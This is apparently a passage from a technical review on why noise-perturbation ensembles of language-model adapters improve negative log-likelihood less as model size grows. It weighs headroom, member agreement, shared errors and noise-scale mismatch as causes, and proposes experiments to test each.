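A large model that already answers 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly can gain at most five points. If this ceiling explains the trend, gains should shrink with model size on a fixed benchmark but stay level when each model is tested on questions that are equally hard for it.

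The benchmark results partly support this explanation. BLoB's absolute reduction in NLL fell almost tenfold from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, but its relative reduction fell much less, so most of the decline reflects the larger models' lower starting loss. The results on specialised text also support it, since disagreement was up to several times higher than on web text and ensembles were more useful.

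The measurements by token difficulty can't show whether headroom is the whole explanation. Disagreement among Pythia models fell with size even on the hardest tokens, but the researchers compared the same tokens at every size, and those tokens become easier as models improve.

A better test would select questions separately for each model, such as those where it gives the right answer a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If noise still helped large models less on these questions, a lack of room to improve could not be the reason. The final scores would need to come from a separate set of questions, because selecting and scoring on the same noisy measurements would distort the comparison.

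### Members agree more

If gains shrink because the members of an ensemble become more alike, the gains should shrink at about the same rate as disagreement. The power laws for separately trained models predict that from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the range in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, disagreement falls to about 69% of its starting value with γ = 0.12 and 53% with γ = 0.20. BLoB's absolute gain fell to about 11% over the same range. The comparison is imperfect because the power laws concern pretrained models and BLoB's gain concerns noisy adapters, but the gap is large enough to suggest that more agreement is at most a small part of the cause.

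The evidence is less clear on whether perturbed copies agree more as models grow. Chen and colleagues found that larger language models tolerate more random noise before their scores change, which suggests that agreement increases with size. The IVON results for ResNets suggest the opposite, and disagreement among the late-branching language models fell only very slowly.

The amount of disagreement also doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is. Kirsch's wider networks disagreed less but detected unfamiliar images slightly better, while Fellaji and Pennerath's networks sometimes detected them worse than chance. An experimenter could separate the amount of disagreement from its usefulness by tuning σ so that copies of a large model disagree with each other as much, on average, as copies of a small one. If the large model still gained less, something other than the amount of disagreement would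 have to be the cause.

### Local noise misses shared errors

Copies that stay close to one trained model may all repeat its mistakes. If so, a perturbation ensemble should have a higher loss at every σ than an equally large ensemble of separately trained models.

Indirect evidence supports this. Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, cite earlier work in which separately trained networks approximated the Bayesian posterior better than methods that explore the area around one solution, such as dropout and the Laplace approximation. They argue that ensembles of separately trained LoRA adapters should therefore do better too. But they did not test the single-solution methods in their Mistral-7B experiments, and the branching results suggest that adapters on one frozen model lose most of the diversity that helps deep ensembles.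 The direct comparison on CIFAR-10 by Mehrtash and colleagues also favoured the deep ensemble by a wide margin.

This explains why the gains might be small, but they would shrink with size only if local noise missed a growing proportion of the errors. The available measurements don't show that. The invisible part of the loss fell faster than the visible part as separately trained models grew, and the larger late-branching models kept more of the disagreement found between separate models. Both results come from ensembles without added noise, so they may not hold for perturbed copies.

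Researchers could use the public seed families to test directly the idea that local noise misses shared errors. They could take one Pythia or Delphi model of each size, choose σ on held-out text, and compare the loss of an ensemble of its perturbed copies with that of an ensemble of the separately trained models. If the two losses were about the same, the idea would be wrong. If the gap stayed constant as models grew, missed errors would explain the low gains but not a decline in them.

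### Noise scales are not matched across sizes

The remaining explanation is that gains only seem to change with size because the same σ has a different effect on each model. If so, the trend should weaken or reverse once each model gets a suitable σ. It isn't obvious which models a shared σ would favour, because the calculation for layers of different widths implies that it disturbs larger models more, while the measurements of noise tolerance suggest that larger models' answers change less.

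Some of the evidence comes from studies that kept σ fixed across model sizes. In Gan and Isola's solution-density measurements, for example, the fixed σ was too large for the smallest model, so the results exaggerated the benefit of size.

Methods that adapt the noise to each model give different trends. In the one comparison by Rosso and colleagues, disagreement under IVON rose with model size. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Training-Free Bayesianization cut the NLL of ordinary adapters by 44% at 0.6 billion weights, 34% at 1.7 and 4 billion, 30% at 8 billion and 33% at 14 billion. The relative gain was nearly constant over the four larger sizes. However, the σ this method finds may not give the best average prediction.

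Researchers can match noise across models in several ways. They can choose σ so that the loss of single copies rises equally in each model, or so that the logits shift by the same amount on average. They can also give each model the σ with the lowest ensemble NLL on held-out questions, which compares the models at their best and is most relevant to someone deciding whether to use the method. To refute the explanation, a study would have to use this last approach on models from one family, trained on the same number of tokens per weight, and still find that the relative gain shrinks with size. The search for σ should include zero, so that the results can show when a model gains nothing from noise.
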